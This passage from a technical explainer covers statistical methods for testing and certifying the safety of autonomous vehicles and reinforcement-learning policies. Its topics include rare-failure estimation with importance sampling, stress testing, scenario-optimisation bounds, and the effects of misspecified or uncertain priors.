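It takes 8.8 billion miles to observe 96 deaths. This is in line with the figure of about 100 failures above, because a 95% margin of 20% corresponds to a standard error of about 10%. Showing that a car is only 5% safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test driving to establish safety from fatal crashes before selling the cars. They added that the human fatality rate changes over time and was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

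When they wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. In late October, the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, put the total at more than 300 million, according to a brief Chinese news item, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

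The fleet has passed 275 million miles, but that does not establish the claim about deaths. Waymo combines fatal crashes with serious injuries in one category, and its published totals do not show that the miles were free of deaths. The company says it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant result on fatalities. The total was 220.6 million in March 2026, so the fleet was adding about 51 million miles a quarter. At that pace, reaching 11 billion would take more than fifty years, though a growing fleet would need less.

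Waymo has driven enough miles to compare its injury crash rate with that of human drivers. It reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, based on about 180 crashes. For crashes causing serious injury or worse, the reduction is 95%, and the published figures imply about three crashes where the human benchmark predicts 58. Three crashes give only a rough estimate of the rate, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be chance. Waymo did this analysis itself, using crash data it makes public. A July 2026 report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety provides some outside support. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026).

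These miles also differ from n independent draws for one fixed policy. Waymo pools many software versions, so part of the record comes from versions no longer in use. The comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas without appreciable snowfall, so more miles in those cities will not show how the cars would drive on snowy roads.

### A guarantee for unseen environments

The 3/n bound requires a definition of failure, such as a death. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) instead derives a performance level from the test results and bounds the probability that the policy falls below it in a new environment. The method uses scenario optimisation, a theory of how far a solution based on randomly sampled conditions will hold for conditions outside the sample. It needs environments drawn from the distribution over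 θ, but that distribution can be unknown.

The simplest version uses nothing beyond the miss probability. Run a fixed policy in N randomly drawn environments, measure its return in each, and call the lowest one $\tilde R$. The risk is the probability that a new environment gives a lower return:

$$r(\pi, \tilde R) = P\left(R(\theta,\pi) < \tilde R\right).$$

This risk can exceed ε only if all N draws missed the worst ε share of environments, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting (1 − ε)ᴺ equal to a small number η and solving for ε gives an upper bound on the risk that holds with confidence 1 − η. For N = 300 and 99% confidence, the bound is about 1.5%.

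In practice the tester cannot measure the returns exactly, so Schnitzer and colleagues run many episodes in each environment and count how often each action leads to each next state. They use the counts to calculate an interval for every transition probability, then calculate the policy's worst expected performance for any probabilities within those intervals. This gives a lower bound on the true performance that is valid with probability at least 1 − γ, where they set γ to 0.01%.

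Even so, all 300 lower bounds are valid together with a probability of only about 97%, which is not enough for 99% confidence overall. The method therefore allows for up to m invalid ones, and ε is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} = \eta - P(\text{more than } m \text{ lower bounds are invalid}).$$

The left side is the probability that at most m of the N draws land in the worst ε share of environments. The right side is the permitted error η minus the chance that too many lower bounds are wrong. With exact measurements and m = 0, the equation reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ = η. The bound holds for any m, so the tester can try several values and keep the smallest ε.

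In one experiment, a simulated drone has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, in wind described by 15 parameters. Training used 300 environments and verification another 300. The method certified a success probability of at least 0.71, with at most a 2.7% risk that the probability would be lower in a new environment. The policy fell below 0.71 in 0.3% of 1,000 fresh environments. Across the six test problems, the observed risk was between 0.2% and 0.5%. The bound was 2.7% in five of them and 5.5% in the sixth, which used only 150 verification environments.

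The 2.7% bound is higher than 0.3% because it has to hold for all but the unluckiest 1% of verification sets. If 301 environments come from the same distribution, the last one is the worst with probability 1/301, or 0.33%, so 0.3% is roughly the risk to expect on average.

A tester can also discard the worst results to certify a higher level of performance at a higher risk. For the drone, discarding the worst five environments raised the bound on risk to 5.2% and the observed risk to 2.3%. Discarding ten raised them to 7.5% and 5.7%.

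Unlike a plain average, the guarantee applies to individual environments, and its bound does not depend on the number of parameters or states. But the guarantee does not reduce the number of tests needed to see a rare failure. Even with exact measurements, certifying a risk of 0.01% at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 environments.

The certificate also doesn't limit how bad the excluded cases are. If the fast car completes 300 trips without meeting ice, the simple version certifies a return of 10 with a risk of at most 1.5%. This is correct because the true risk is 1%, but the return in that 1% of cases is −500. Even a useless policy can have a valid certificate. For one policy in a task with a semi-autonomous vehicle, the certified success probability was 0.0002, with the same 2.7% bound on the risk of doing worse.

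The theorem also assumes that the verification environments are independent draws and that future environments come from the same distribution. If the drone's operators collect data on randomly chosen days throughout the year, the bound applies to other such days, but if they fly only in summer, it does not cover winter. If they draw the wind from a simulator's prior, the 2.7% is a share of that prior, so the real risk can be higher if the prior is wrong, no matter how many environments they verify.

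## How can a test seek out rare failures and still estimate how often they occur?

A tester who suspects that ice is dangerous can simulate twenty icy trips and see the fast policy crash on every one. That is enough for an engineer who wants to find and fix a failure, but it would mislead anyone who needs to know how often the car will crash, because the crash rate is 100% in the test and 1% under the prior. A method can therefore be good at finding failures and poor at estimating their rate, or the reverse.

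### Importance weights on the icy road

The correction that Frank and colleagues use in training also works in testing. Suppose the tester draws parameter values from a test distribution t(θ) instead of the prior, and multiplies each return by its importance weight:

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(\theta_i)}{t(\theta_i)}\, R(\theta_i, \pi), \qquad \theta_i \sim t(\theta).$$

This estimate is unbiased as long as t gives some probability to every value that contributes to J.

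If half of the test trips are icy and each result is weighted as in training (0.02 for ice and 1.98 for a dry road), the variance of a single result for the fast policy falls by a factor of 11.6, from about 2,575 to 222. So 100 of these trips give as precise an estimate as about 1,160 random ones.

Adding icy trips to the test lowers the variance only up to a point. The variance is lowest, at 198, when about 34% of the trips are icy. If 99% are icy, it rises to about 9,800, nearly four times the variance of random testing, because the few dry trips get a weight of 99. The best test distribution also depends on the policy. For the slow policy, random testing has a variance of only 0.01, and making half of the trips icy raises it to 35.

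With only two known conditions, one trip under each would be enough, as in FPO. Weighted sampling is useful when θ has too many possible values to list and nobody knows which ones are dangerous.

### Learning from weaker policies

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this situation using two simulated tasks. In Driving, a car follows a racetrack whose shape is described by 12 numbers, and it fails if it hits a wall. In Humanoid, a jointed body has to remain standing, and it fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. Here θ is the track shape or the starting pose. Unlike ice, the starting pose isn't hidden, because the humanoid can sense it, but the tester can still set it and draw it from a prior.

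Let f(θ) be the probability that the policy fails at θ. This probability can lie between 0 and 1 because the policy and the simulator may have randomness that the tester cannot control. If the tester knew f, the fastest way to find a failure would be to run the policy repeatedly at the θ where f is highest. But learning f from the finished policy is impractical because failures are so rare. After about 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid policy failed once in 110,000 episodes, so even a test as long as the training would yield only about three failures.

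Uesato and colleagues therefore learned f from earlier versions of the same policy, which fail much more often. During training, they recorded each episode's parameter value, how far training had progressed, how much random exploration the policy was using, and whether it failed. They then trained a neural network to predict failure from the other three. This required no episodes beyond those already run to train the policy.

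To search for a failure, the method draws a large set of candidate conditions from the prior (1,000 for Driving and 10,000 for Humanoid) and runs the policy on the one with the highest predicted failure probability. If the policy doesn't fail, the method draws a new set. Since every candidate comes from the prior, the method cannot test conditions that the prior excludes.

### The best test distribution for a failure rate

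To estimate the failure rate P, the tester records C = 1 for a failure and C = 0 otherwise, and averages the weighted outcomes. The mean of this estimate is P for any suitable t, so the best t is the one that minimises the mean square of a single weighted outcome,

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(\frac{p(\theta)}{t(\theta)}\right)^2 C\right] = \sum_\theta \frac{p(\theta)^2 f(\theta)}{t(\theta)}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the minimum is at

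$$t^*(\theta) = \frac{p(\theta)\sqrt{f(\theta)}}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\theta')\sqrt{f(\theta')}}.$$

Suppose a new car crashes on 25% of icy trips and 0.01% of dry ones, with ice still at 1%. Its crash rate is about 0.26%. The formula puts ice in 34% of the tests and reduces the variance by a factor of 12. Without the square root, the formula would sample each condition in proportion to its share of the crashes, p(θ)f(θ), which would put ice in 96% of the tests. If every condition has some chance of failure, that would not reduce the variance, because the sum above would equal P, as it does under random testing. The few dry trips would each have a weight of 26, so an occasional dry crash would throw the estimate off.

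The tester can sample from t* without calculating it, by a procedure called rejection sampling. The algorithm draws θ from the prior and accepts it with probability √f(θ), using the predictor's value for f. If it rejects the value, it draws again. It runs the policy only on accepted values. After T runs, the estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{Z}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{C_i}{\sqrt{f(\theta_i)}},$$

where Z is the average of √f over a very large number of draws from the prior. Computing Z requires no simulation, only many calls to the predictor. The algorithm also lets the tester replace the square root with another power of f, a higher one if the predictor tends to overestimate failure and a lower one if it tends to underestimate.

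An error in the predictor affects the variance of the estimate but not its expected value, provided that f is never zero where the policy can fail. If the predictor overestimates every failure probability by a factor of ten, even the test distribution stays the same, because the factor cancels. The predictor can therefore be trained on data from weaker policies. An early version of the car may crash far more often than the final one, but the predictor only needs to learn that ice is much more dangerous than a dry road.

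### How many episodes it saved

The table compares random testing with the predictor-guided method. The search figures are medians over five policies per task. An estimate counts as reliable if it has a 95% probability of falling within a factor of three of the true failure rate.

| Episodes needed | Driving, random | Driving, guided | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
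| For a reliable estimate | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Random testing would take 77 hours on average to find a humanoid failure. The guided search took 6 minutes, after 70 minutes of training the predictor.

On Humanoid, the method needed about 3,100 times fewer episodes to find a failure, but only 34 times fewer to estimate the failure rate. A search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion. Estimating the rate to within a factor of three is also a loose standard. Random testing would need about 11 million episodes to measure a rate of one in 110,000 to within 10%.

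Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, which reruns the conditions that caused failures in training, starting with the most recent. On Humanoid, it needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing. But a policy can learn to handle those conditions and still fail under others. One of the five humanoid policies had done so, and the search had to fall back on random tests.

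Another experiment compared ways to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures for 36 of them, so the tester could only pick one of those at random. The guided estimator selected a policy more than three times as reliable as a random pick from those 36. Taking the last policy would not have solved the problem, because reliability did not improve steadily over training.

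### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

The method assumes that weak and strong policies fail in related ways. Suppose low sun blinds the new car's camera on 0.5% of trips, and the car always crashes when this happens. Its earlier versions drove slowly enough to stop in time, so the predictor gives low-sun trips the same 0.01% crash probability as other dry trips. The true crash rate is now about 0.76%, and low sun causes two-thirds of the crashes.

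In 100 guided tests, the tester should see about eight crashes on ice. But there is a 71% chance that none of the 100 trips has low sun, and in that case the estimate averages 0.26%, about a third of the true rate. The error bar calculated from the results would be about 0.08 percentage points, so the tester could not tell from the data that the estimate was too low. Random testing is only slightly better at finding low sun, missing it in 61% of 100-trip test sets, but the guided test is more misleading because seeing eight crashes gives the tester more reason to trust the result. The estimate is still unbiased, since a single low-sun crash adds about 1.5 percentage points and makes up for the sets that contain none.

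*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies failures in language model outputs, calls this problem under-coverage and warns that the estimate can collapse even though failures appear more often. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with finite-sample guarantees, which ordinary error bars lack.

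Uesato and colleagues give several replies to the problem. The main one is that random testing on a practical budget is unlikely to reveal any failure, so even an imperfect guided test is a large improvement. This argument is convincing for finding failures but weaker for estimating their rate, because a tester who has seen no failures at least knows that the rate is still uncertain.

They also point out that a predictor trained on weak policies usually overestimates failure probabilities. But they explain that the overall level of its predictions matters less than how they compare across conditions. Overestimating everything equally would not help with low sun, which the predictor ranks too low relative to ice. Their design for Humanoid addresses this more directly by predicting from the most similar poses in the training data and giving a higher failure probability to poses unlike any in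 that data. This helps with unfamiliar conditions, but not with a familiar condition that has become dangerous as the policy changed.

Another safeguard is to run random and guided tests side by side. If the random tests find several failures, the tester uses the estimate from those tests, and otherwise uses the estimate from the guided tests. This takes at most twice as many tests as random testing alone. It doesn't protect against a failure that is too rare for the random tests to find and that the predictor also misses.

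The accuracy of the estimates is the best evidence that the predictor covered the important failures. If it had badly undersampled some kind of failure, the estimates would have varied wildly, and they did not. Uesato and colleagues checked the estimates against true rates, which they measured with 5 million random episodes on Driving and 20 million on Humanoid. A tester who could run that many random episodes would not need the method, so users on other tasks have to partly assume that it covers the important failures.

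### Using near misses

Older methods for estimating rare failures need a score of how close each episode came to failure, such as the smallest distance between a car and an obstacle, but they don't need weaker policies.

The cross-entropy method uses the score to adjust the test distribution in stages. It runs a batch of episodes, keeps the fraction that came closest to failure, fits a new distribution to their parameter values, and samples the next batch from it. The threshold tightens until failures are common, and importance weights then correct the final estimate. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes this as refining the distribution through a sequence of increasingly rare intermediate failure regions.

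Subset simulation splits a small probability into a product of larger ones. Suppose a car comes within 2 metres of an obstacle in 10% of episodes, within 1 metre in 10% of those, within 30 centimetres in 10% of those, and collides in 10% of those. The collision rate is then 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The tester can estimate each 10% from perhaps a thousand episodes, for about 4,000 in total, while random testing takes 10,000 on average to produce one collision. To get enough episodes for the later stages, the method makes small random changes to parameter values that led to a near miss and keeps the changes that still bring the car within the required distance.

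Both methods can concentrate on one kind of failure and miss another. A single bell-shaped distribution, for instance, fits two separate failure regions poorly. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) instead uses a mixture of distributions and adapts them together. In the paper's numerical examples, this method accurately estimated failure probabilities between one in 100 and one in 100,000, and its advantage over variants of subset simulation and the cross-entropy method grew as failures became rarer.

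Uesato and colleagues did not compare their method with these two because they recorded only whether a policy failed. Without a score, the cross-entropy method would have needed far more than 300,000 humanoid episodes to collect enough failures. They could have built a score from the lowest height of the humanoid's head or the car's distance from the wall, but they did not test whether one would have helped. A score is useful only if near misses resemble real failures, and a car whose camera suddenly fails may have no near misses before it crashes.

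### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing trains a second reinforcement learning agent to cause failures. This agent chooses a disturbance at every time step and earns more reward for likelier disturbances. If the episode ends without a collision, the agent gets a penalty that increases with the smallest distance between the vehicles.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the disturbance is an error in the truck's estimate of the car's position. They also tested diffusion-based failure sampling, which, like the cross-entropy method, repeatedly keeps the most dangerous cases and fits a distribution to them. Here, though, the distribution is a diffusion model, a type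 of neural network better known for generating images.

Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 episodes. After 1,000 training episodes each, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 episodes, and diffusion-based sampling in 3.1%. The diffusion method's errors were about as likely as random ones, while those from adaptive stress testing were far less likely, so the lower collision rate does not make the diffusion method worse. Warner and colleagues warn that adaptive stress testing is prone to mode collapse, in which all the failures follow one pattern. The diffusion method found more varied failures. In four of its nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, but the planning software could have prevented the other five.

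Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash. The random tests suggest that the crash rate is below about 0.15% for this scenario and this distribution of errors. That figure does not estimate the crash rate on real roads, because Warner and colleagues chose the distribution to represent the largest errors that a sensor meeting its specification should make, rather than measuring the errors of real sensors.

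### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

In traffic, much of the danger comes from other drivers, who make new decisions many times a second. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, treat the whole sequence of these manoeuvres as the condition that the tester samples. Its importance weight is a product with one factor for each decision,

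$$w = \prod_{k} \frac{p(u_k \mid s_k)}{t(u_k \mid s_k)},$$

where $u_k$ is the manoeuvre at step k and $s_k$ is the traffic situation. OFFER's weights have the same form and become unstable over long episodes. Feng and colleagues limit the problem by letting the surrounding vehicles drive naturally almost all the time. Only one vehicle at a time, at moments when a crash is possible, becomes more likely to make a dangerous move. At every other step the factor is exactly 1.

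A neural network learns how likely the dangerous move should be. In a related task, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, ordinary reinforcement learning failed because most of the data came from harmless driving. Feng and colleagues removed the harmless steps, 99.3% of the total, and joined the remaining ones, which allowed the network to learn. To train it for estimation, they penalised crashes that had large importance weights, since these add most to the estimate's variance.

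Each test covered 400 metres of a simulated two-lane highway. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in natural traffic and about 91,000 in the trained environment. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained environment (0.321% of tests, compared with 0.0000158% in natural traffic), but the number of tests needed fell only by a factor of about 2,100 because the weights varied. After weighting, the crash rate, the mix of crash types and the impact speeds agreed with those in natural traffic.

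One variant failed in the same way as the earlier low-sun example. Its network learned only from episodes it had generated itself. The number of crashes rose during training, which looked like progress, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule. They could recognise the underestimate because they also had 234 million tests in natural traffic to compare it with.

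They then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with simulated traffic. The estimates reached the 30% target after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. They calculated that reaching it with natural traffic would require more than 20 million tests on each track. These are the largest reductions in testing in the study, but also the hardest to verify, since nobody can run 20 million tests on a track. The 30% margin comes from the same small sample, so it cannot account for a type of crash that never occurred in that sample.

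*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this method into a proposed independent safety test that separates the two tasks. The Behavioral Competency Test puts a car through known situations at several levels of risk, like a driving exam. The Driving Intelligence Test uses importance weights to estimate the car's crash rate in simulated traffic. Neither test requires access to the car's software.

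The same group applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). The system passed 6 of 14 competencies. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it had a collision in 79% of cases, a figure that reflects the deliberate choice of difficult cases. The Driving Intelligence Test gave a crash rate of 0.00301 per mile, about 1,000 times that of human drivers. It also revealed failures that nobody had specified in advance, including unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which the developers then fixed.

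This was an undemanding test of the method's efficiency because the system was so unsafe. It crashed about once every 330 miles, so some 33,000 simulated miles of natural traffic would have been enough to measure its crash rate to within 10%. A car as safe as a human driver would need about a thousand times as many miles.

Liu and colleagues checked the traffic model against Michigan's crash records. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records, and the mix of crash types was similar. They had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds or waiting times. The tests also covered only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, so icy roads had a probability of zero, and importance weighting could not correct the estimate for their absence.

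## What if the prior is wrong?

An estimate of J reflects performance in deployment only if the prior matches the deployment distribution. In the icy-road example, designers who assume ice on 1% of trips choose the slow policy. If ice occurs on 0.5% of trips, the fast policy is better, with an expected return of 7.45 against about 6.0. If ice occurs on 3% of trips, the fast policy's expected return falls to −5.3, while the slow policy's is still 5.97.

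A larger test set drawn from the same prior reduces sampling error but cannot correct an error in the prior. Suppose the true frequency of ice is 0.5%, which gives the fast policy an expected return of 7.45. After 100 simulated trips at 1% ice, the standard error of its average return is about 5, so an average of 4.9 is still compatible with the true value. After a million trips, the standard error is 0.05, and the designers can report an expected return of 4.9 ± 0.1, which is off by about 50 standard errors.

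### How much an error in the prior matters

Let p be the prior and p* the deployment distribution. The return at each parameter value, R(θ, π), is the same under both, so the error in expected return is

$$J_{p^*}(\pi) - J_p(\pi) = \sum_\theta \left[p^*(\theta) - p(\theta)\right] R(\theta, \pi).$$

With only two conditions, raising the probability of ice lowers the probability of dry roads by the same amount, so the sum reduces to the error in the probability of ice times the gap between the icy and dry returns. The gap is 510 for the fast policy, so an error of half a percentage point changes its expected return by 2.55. The same error changes the slow policy's expected return by 0.005, because its gap is 1.

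The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Expected return drops most when that probability moves from the condition with the best return to the one with the worst, so the error in expected return is at most TV times the range of the returns, for any number of conditions.

Underestimating how often ice occurs can lose more points than overestimating it. Designers who assume too much ice and choose the slow policy lose at most 4 points per trip, even if ice never occurs. If they assume an ice rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 3%, they choose the fast policy and lose 11.3 points per trip, and the loss grows as ice becomes more common.

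### A bound for algorithms that learn as they go

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a more reassuring result for Thompson sampling. This algorithm chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of actions whose average rewards are unknown. It starts with a prior over those averages and updates it after each reward. At each step it draws one set of averages from the current distribution and takes the action with the highest average in that draw.

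Suppose the true averages come from a distribution P, but the algorithm uses P′ as its prior. Over H steps, its expected total reward differs from that of Thompson sampling with the correct prior by at most

$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P, P') \cdot B,$$

where B is a limit on the gap between the best and worst average rewards in any one environment. One factor of H arises because a wrong prior has H chances to change an action. The other arises because, once the two versions have diverged, they can differ by up to B at every step. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the H² cannot be avoided in general. When there are many more actions than steps, some pairs of priors produce a loss of that order.

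The bound is useful only if B is moderate. On the icy road with a single trip, B is 505, the difference between a slow trip and a crash. For priors of 1% and 0.5%, the bound is 2 × 0.005 × 505 = 5.05 points, more than the fast policy's entire advantage on a dry road. If a crash counted as −1,000,000, an error of one in 100,000 in the probability of ice would change the fast policy's expected return by 10 points. If losses are unbounded, two arbitrarily close priors can give very different expected returns. The theorem extends to some unbounded rewards, but only if extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution. The accident grades described earlier, where each grade has ten times the loss and one-twentieth the probability of the one before, do not meet that condition.

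The theorem also compares Thompson sampling under a wrong prior only with Thompson sampling under the right one, so a small difference doesn't mean that either performs well. In the icy-road example, a single trip gives the algorithm nothing to learn from, so with a 1% prior it draws "dry" and drives fast 99% of the time, and with a 0.5% prior it does so 99.5% of the time. The wrong prior therefore lowers the average score by less than a hundredth of a point. But if ice occurs on 3% of trips and the prior is exactly right, Thompson sampling still drives fast on 97% of trips and averages about −5.0.

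Some algorithms have no such guarantee. Simchowitz and colleagues describe one that always takes a particular action if the prior assigns any nonzero probability to a world where that action is best. Raising that probability from zero to just above zero can then change every action. Worst-case return has the same discontinuity, as in the icy road example when the probability of ice reached zero.

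Learning can make up for a bad prior if it has enough steps and the prior gives the true environment some probability. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) shows that in hard cases the total shortfall over T steps grows in proportion to √(T/p), where p is the prior probability of the true model. A prior that gives the true model a hundredth as much probability can make the shortfall ten times as large. Learning can't make up for a bad prior if failure comes too early, such as when a car crashes on its first icy trip.

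### Estimating the prior from real trials

Designers can replace a guessed prior with one based on data from the physical system. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, describe several methods that do this from an existing log, with no further trials. BayesSim trains a model that takes recorded runs and predicts a posterior distribution over the simulator's parameters. DROID adjusts the parameters until the simulator reproduces a single human demonstration. DROPO fits a normal distribution, choosing its mean and covariance to make the recorded data as probable as possible:

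$$\hat\phi = \arg\max_\phi \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p_\phi}\left[P_\theta(s' \mid s, a)\right].$$

Each term covers one recorded step, in which action a in state s led to state s′. The expectation is the probability of that outcome, averaged over simulators drawn from the candidate distribution $p_\phi$. This probability is low if the distribution is centered on the wrong parameters, or if it is so wide that it assigns much of the probability to outcomes that did not occur.

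*DROPO* (2022) reports that in simulation the method could compensate for a wrong value of one physical parameter and still produce policies that did well. The paper also tests the method on two physical tasks, sliding a hockey puck and pushing a box. For the box, the method fitted the distribution to a single trajectory, which a person recorded by guiding the robot arm by hand. According to Fickinger and colleagues, DROPO transferred better than DROID, BayesSim and uniform randomisation on standard benchmarks.

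Fickinger and colleagues supply the theory for this approach. They assume that the data come from one real system, that some setting of the simulator matches it exactly, and that the data are informative enough to identify that setting. Under these assumptions, the fitted distribution converges to the true parameter value as the log grows, and its variance shrinks to zero. If the data are less informative, it converges to a set of distributions that explain the log equally well. For example, a log in which the car never brakes may contain little information about the brakes.

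Fitting the prior to logged data can collapse it to a single value. This is the right result when the prior expresses doubt about a fixed fact, such as the friction of one robot's joints, because it removes caution that is no longer needed. But a single value cannot represent how often a changing condition occurs. If the log covers one dry week, the fit may put all its probability on dry roads, and the policy will lose whatever caution about wet roads the original prior had given it.

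Designers need many separate episodes to estimate how often each kind of environment occurs. Simchowitz and colleagues study an algorithm that explores for several episodes, each in an environment newly drawn from the true distribution. It then estimates the prior from the results and runs Thompson sampling with that estimate. In simulated bandit problems, the algorithm did better when it estimated features such as the prior's variance as well as its mean.

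Estimating how often a rare condition occurs is slow. If 1 of 100 observed trips is icy, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, which is too wide to settle the choice between the fast and slow policies. Designers have an advantage over testers here because they can count icy days in old weather records without driving a car on any of them.

### Preparing for a set of distributions

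If the data leave the prior uncertain, designers can optimise for the worst distribution in a set 𝒫 around their best estimate:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}\left[R(\theta, \pi)\right].$$

This is distributionally robust optimisation, which lies between trusting one prior and guarding against the single worst parameter value. The size of the set determines how close it is to either. If the best estimate is 0.1% ice and the set allows an error of half a percentage point, its worst distribution has 0.6% ice, and the fast policy still scores higher than the slow one, 6.94 against 5.99. If the set allows a full percentage point, the fast policy falls to 4.39 and the slow one wins. The switch occurs at an error of about 0.69 points, so designers can choose between the policies without knowing the frequency of ice, provided they decide how far off their estimate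 could be.

Designers also have to decide which distributions count as near the original. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures both how much probability moves and how far. For example, three distributions might spread object lengths evenly over 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3 metres. By total variation, all three are equally far apart because none of them overlap. By Wasserstein distance, the 2–3 metre distribution is twice as far from the 0–1 metre distribution as the 1–2 metre distribution is. A Wasserstein set can also contain conditions to which the original distribution gave zero probability, as long as they are close to conditions it included.

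Their method, DRAGEN, is meant for environments that a few named parameters cannot describe, such as the shapes of household objects. It starts from a collection of example environments and repeats three steps:

1. Train a network that compresses each environment into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it from them, along with a second network that predicts the policy's cost from those numbers.
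2. Shift the numbers for each example in the direction that raises the predicted cost, with a penalty for moving far from the original, and reconstruct new environments from the results.
3. Add these environments to the collection and retrain the policy.

A mug might turn into one with a smaller opening. Limiting how fast the predicted cost can change with the numbers that describe the mug helps make distance reflect differences that matter for the task. Without such a limit, a large set might contain mugs of every colour but hardly any new shapes, so the policy would become robust to colour, which is irrelevant to the task.

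Ren and Majumdar tested DRAGEN on swinging up a simulated pendulum using camera images and on grasping objects. They report that its policies performed well in unfamiliar environments and transferred to a physical arm better than policies trained with domain randomisation. However, the formal bound applies to the predicted cost, so its reliability depends on the predictor's accuracy.

Training for a wide set of distributions has a drawback even for policies that can adapt. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) studies policies that get a few episodes to explore each new task, such as finding a goal at an unknown location. A policy trained on one region of goals explored badly when the goal lay slightly outside that region. Training for a wide set avoids this problem, but the policy then adapts more slowly because it has more possibilities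 to rule out.

DiAMetR trains several policies, each for a wider set of task distributions than the last, and uses Thompson sampling at test time to find the one that suits the actual tasks. It worked across a range of distribution shifts in simulated robotics problems. Like the method of Zeng and Dixit, it requires trials in which failure is acceptable.

Xie and colleagues make a policy less cautious within a single episode as it learns about its environment. In their peg task, the robot can learn the strength of its motors from a few movements, but it cannot learn the size of the peg before choosing a box. In their method, SIRSA, several networks estimate the hidden parameters from the recent history. The average of the estimates becomes the centre of a new uncertainty set, and their disagreement becomes its width. The policy takes this set as an input and optimises CVaR over it, so it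 becomes less cautious about the motors while staying cautious about the peg. Xie and colleagues report that the policy also coped with priors that were wrong at the start of the episode. On the icy road, the policy could not correct a wrong prior in time if the only evidence of ice were the skid.

### Bayesian ambiguity sets

In a robust Markov decision process, designers score a policy by its worst-case return over an "ambiguity set" of possible transition probabilities, and they can also use data to determine the size of this set. They usually choose a confidence region that contains the true probabilities with, say, 90% confidence. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Russel and Petrik, 2019) shows that this is more cautious than necessary when the aim is a return that the policy will reach with 90% probability.

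In an example with three states, the prior treats all combinations of transition probabilities as equally likely, and the data contain ten transitions out of state 1: three back to state 1, two to state 2 and five to state 3. If reaching state 3 earns a reward of 1 and the other states earn nothing, the expected return is the probability of reaching state 3. After the update, this probability has a mean of 0.46 and is above 0.29 with 90% probability, so 0.29 is a safe estimate of the return. A 90% region of equal width around the mean has to extend down to 0.24 or lower, because it also protects against errors that would raise the return or leave it unchanged.

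In a longer task, the designers do not know in advance which errors would be harmful, because that depends on the value of each state, which in turn depends on the policy. Russel and Petrik's algorithm, RSVF, starts with one guess at the values and builds a small set that is safe for that guess. It computes the best policy for the set and checks whether the set is also safe for the resulting values. If not, it adds those values to its list, builds a new set that is safe for the whole list and tries again. Their implementation falls back on an ordinary Bayesian region after 100 rounds.

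The RSVF paper proves that the final return estimate is safe with the chosen probability, but not that it is close to the true return. The paper notes that the lowest possible return is always a safe estimate too. The evidence that RSVF is less conservative than earlier methods comes from experiments.

The guarantee also depends on its own prior. In the example, the uniform prior has as much influence as three extra observations, compared with ten real ones. If the prior is badly wrong and there are few data, the "90%" is wrong too. Non-Bayesian confidence regions avoid this dependence but are more conservative.

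### The worst-case prior

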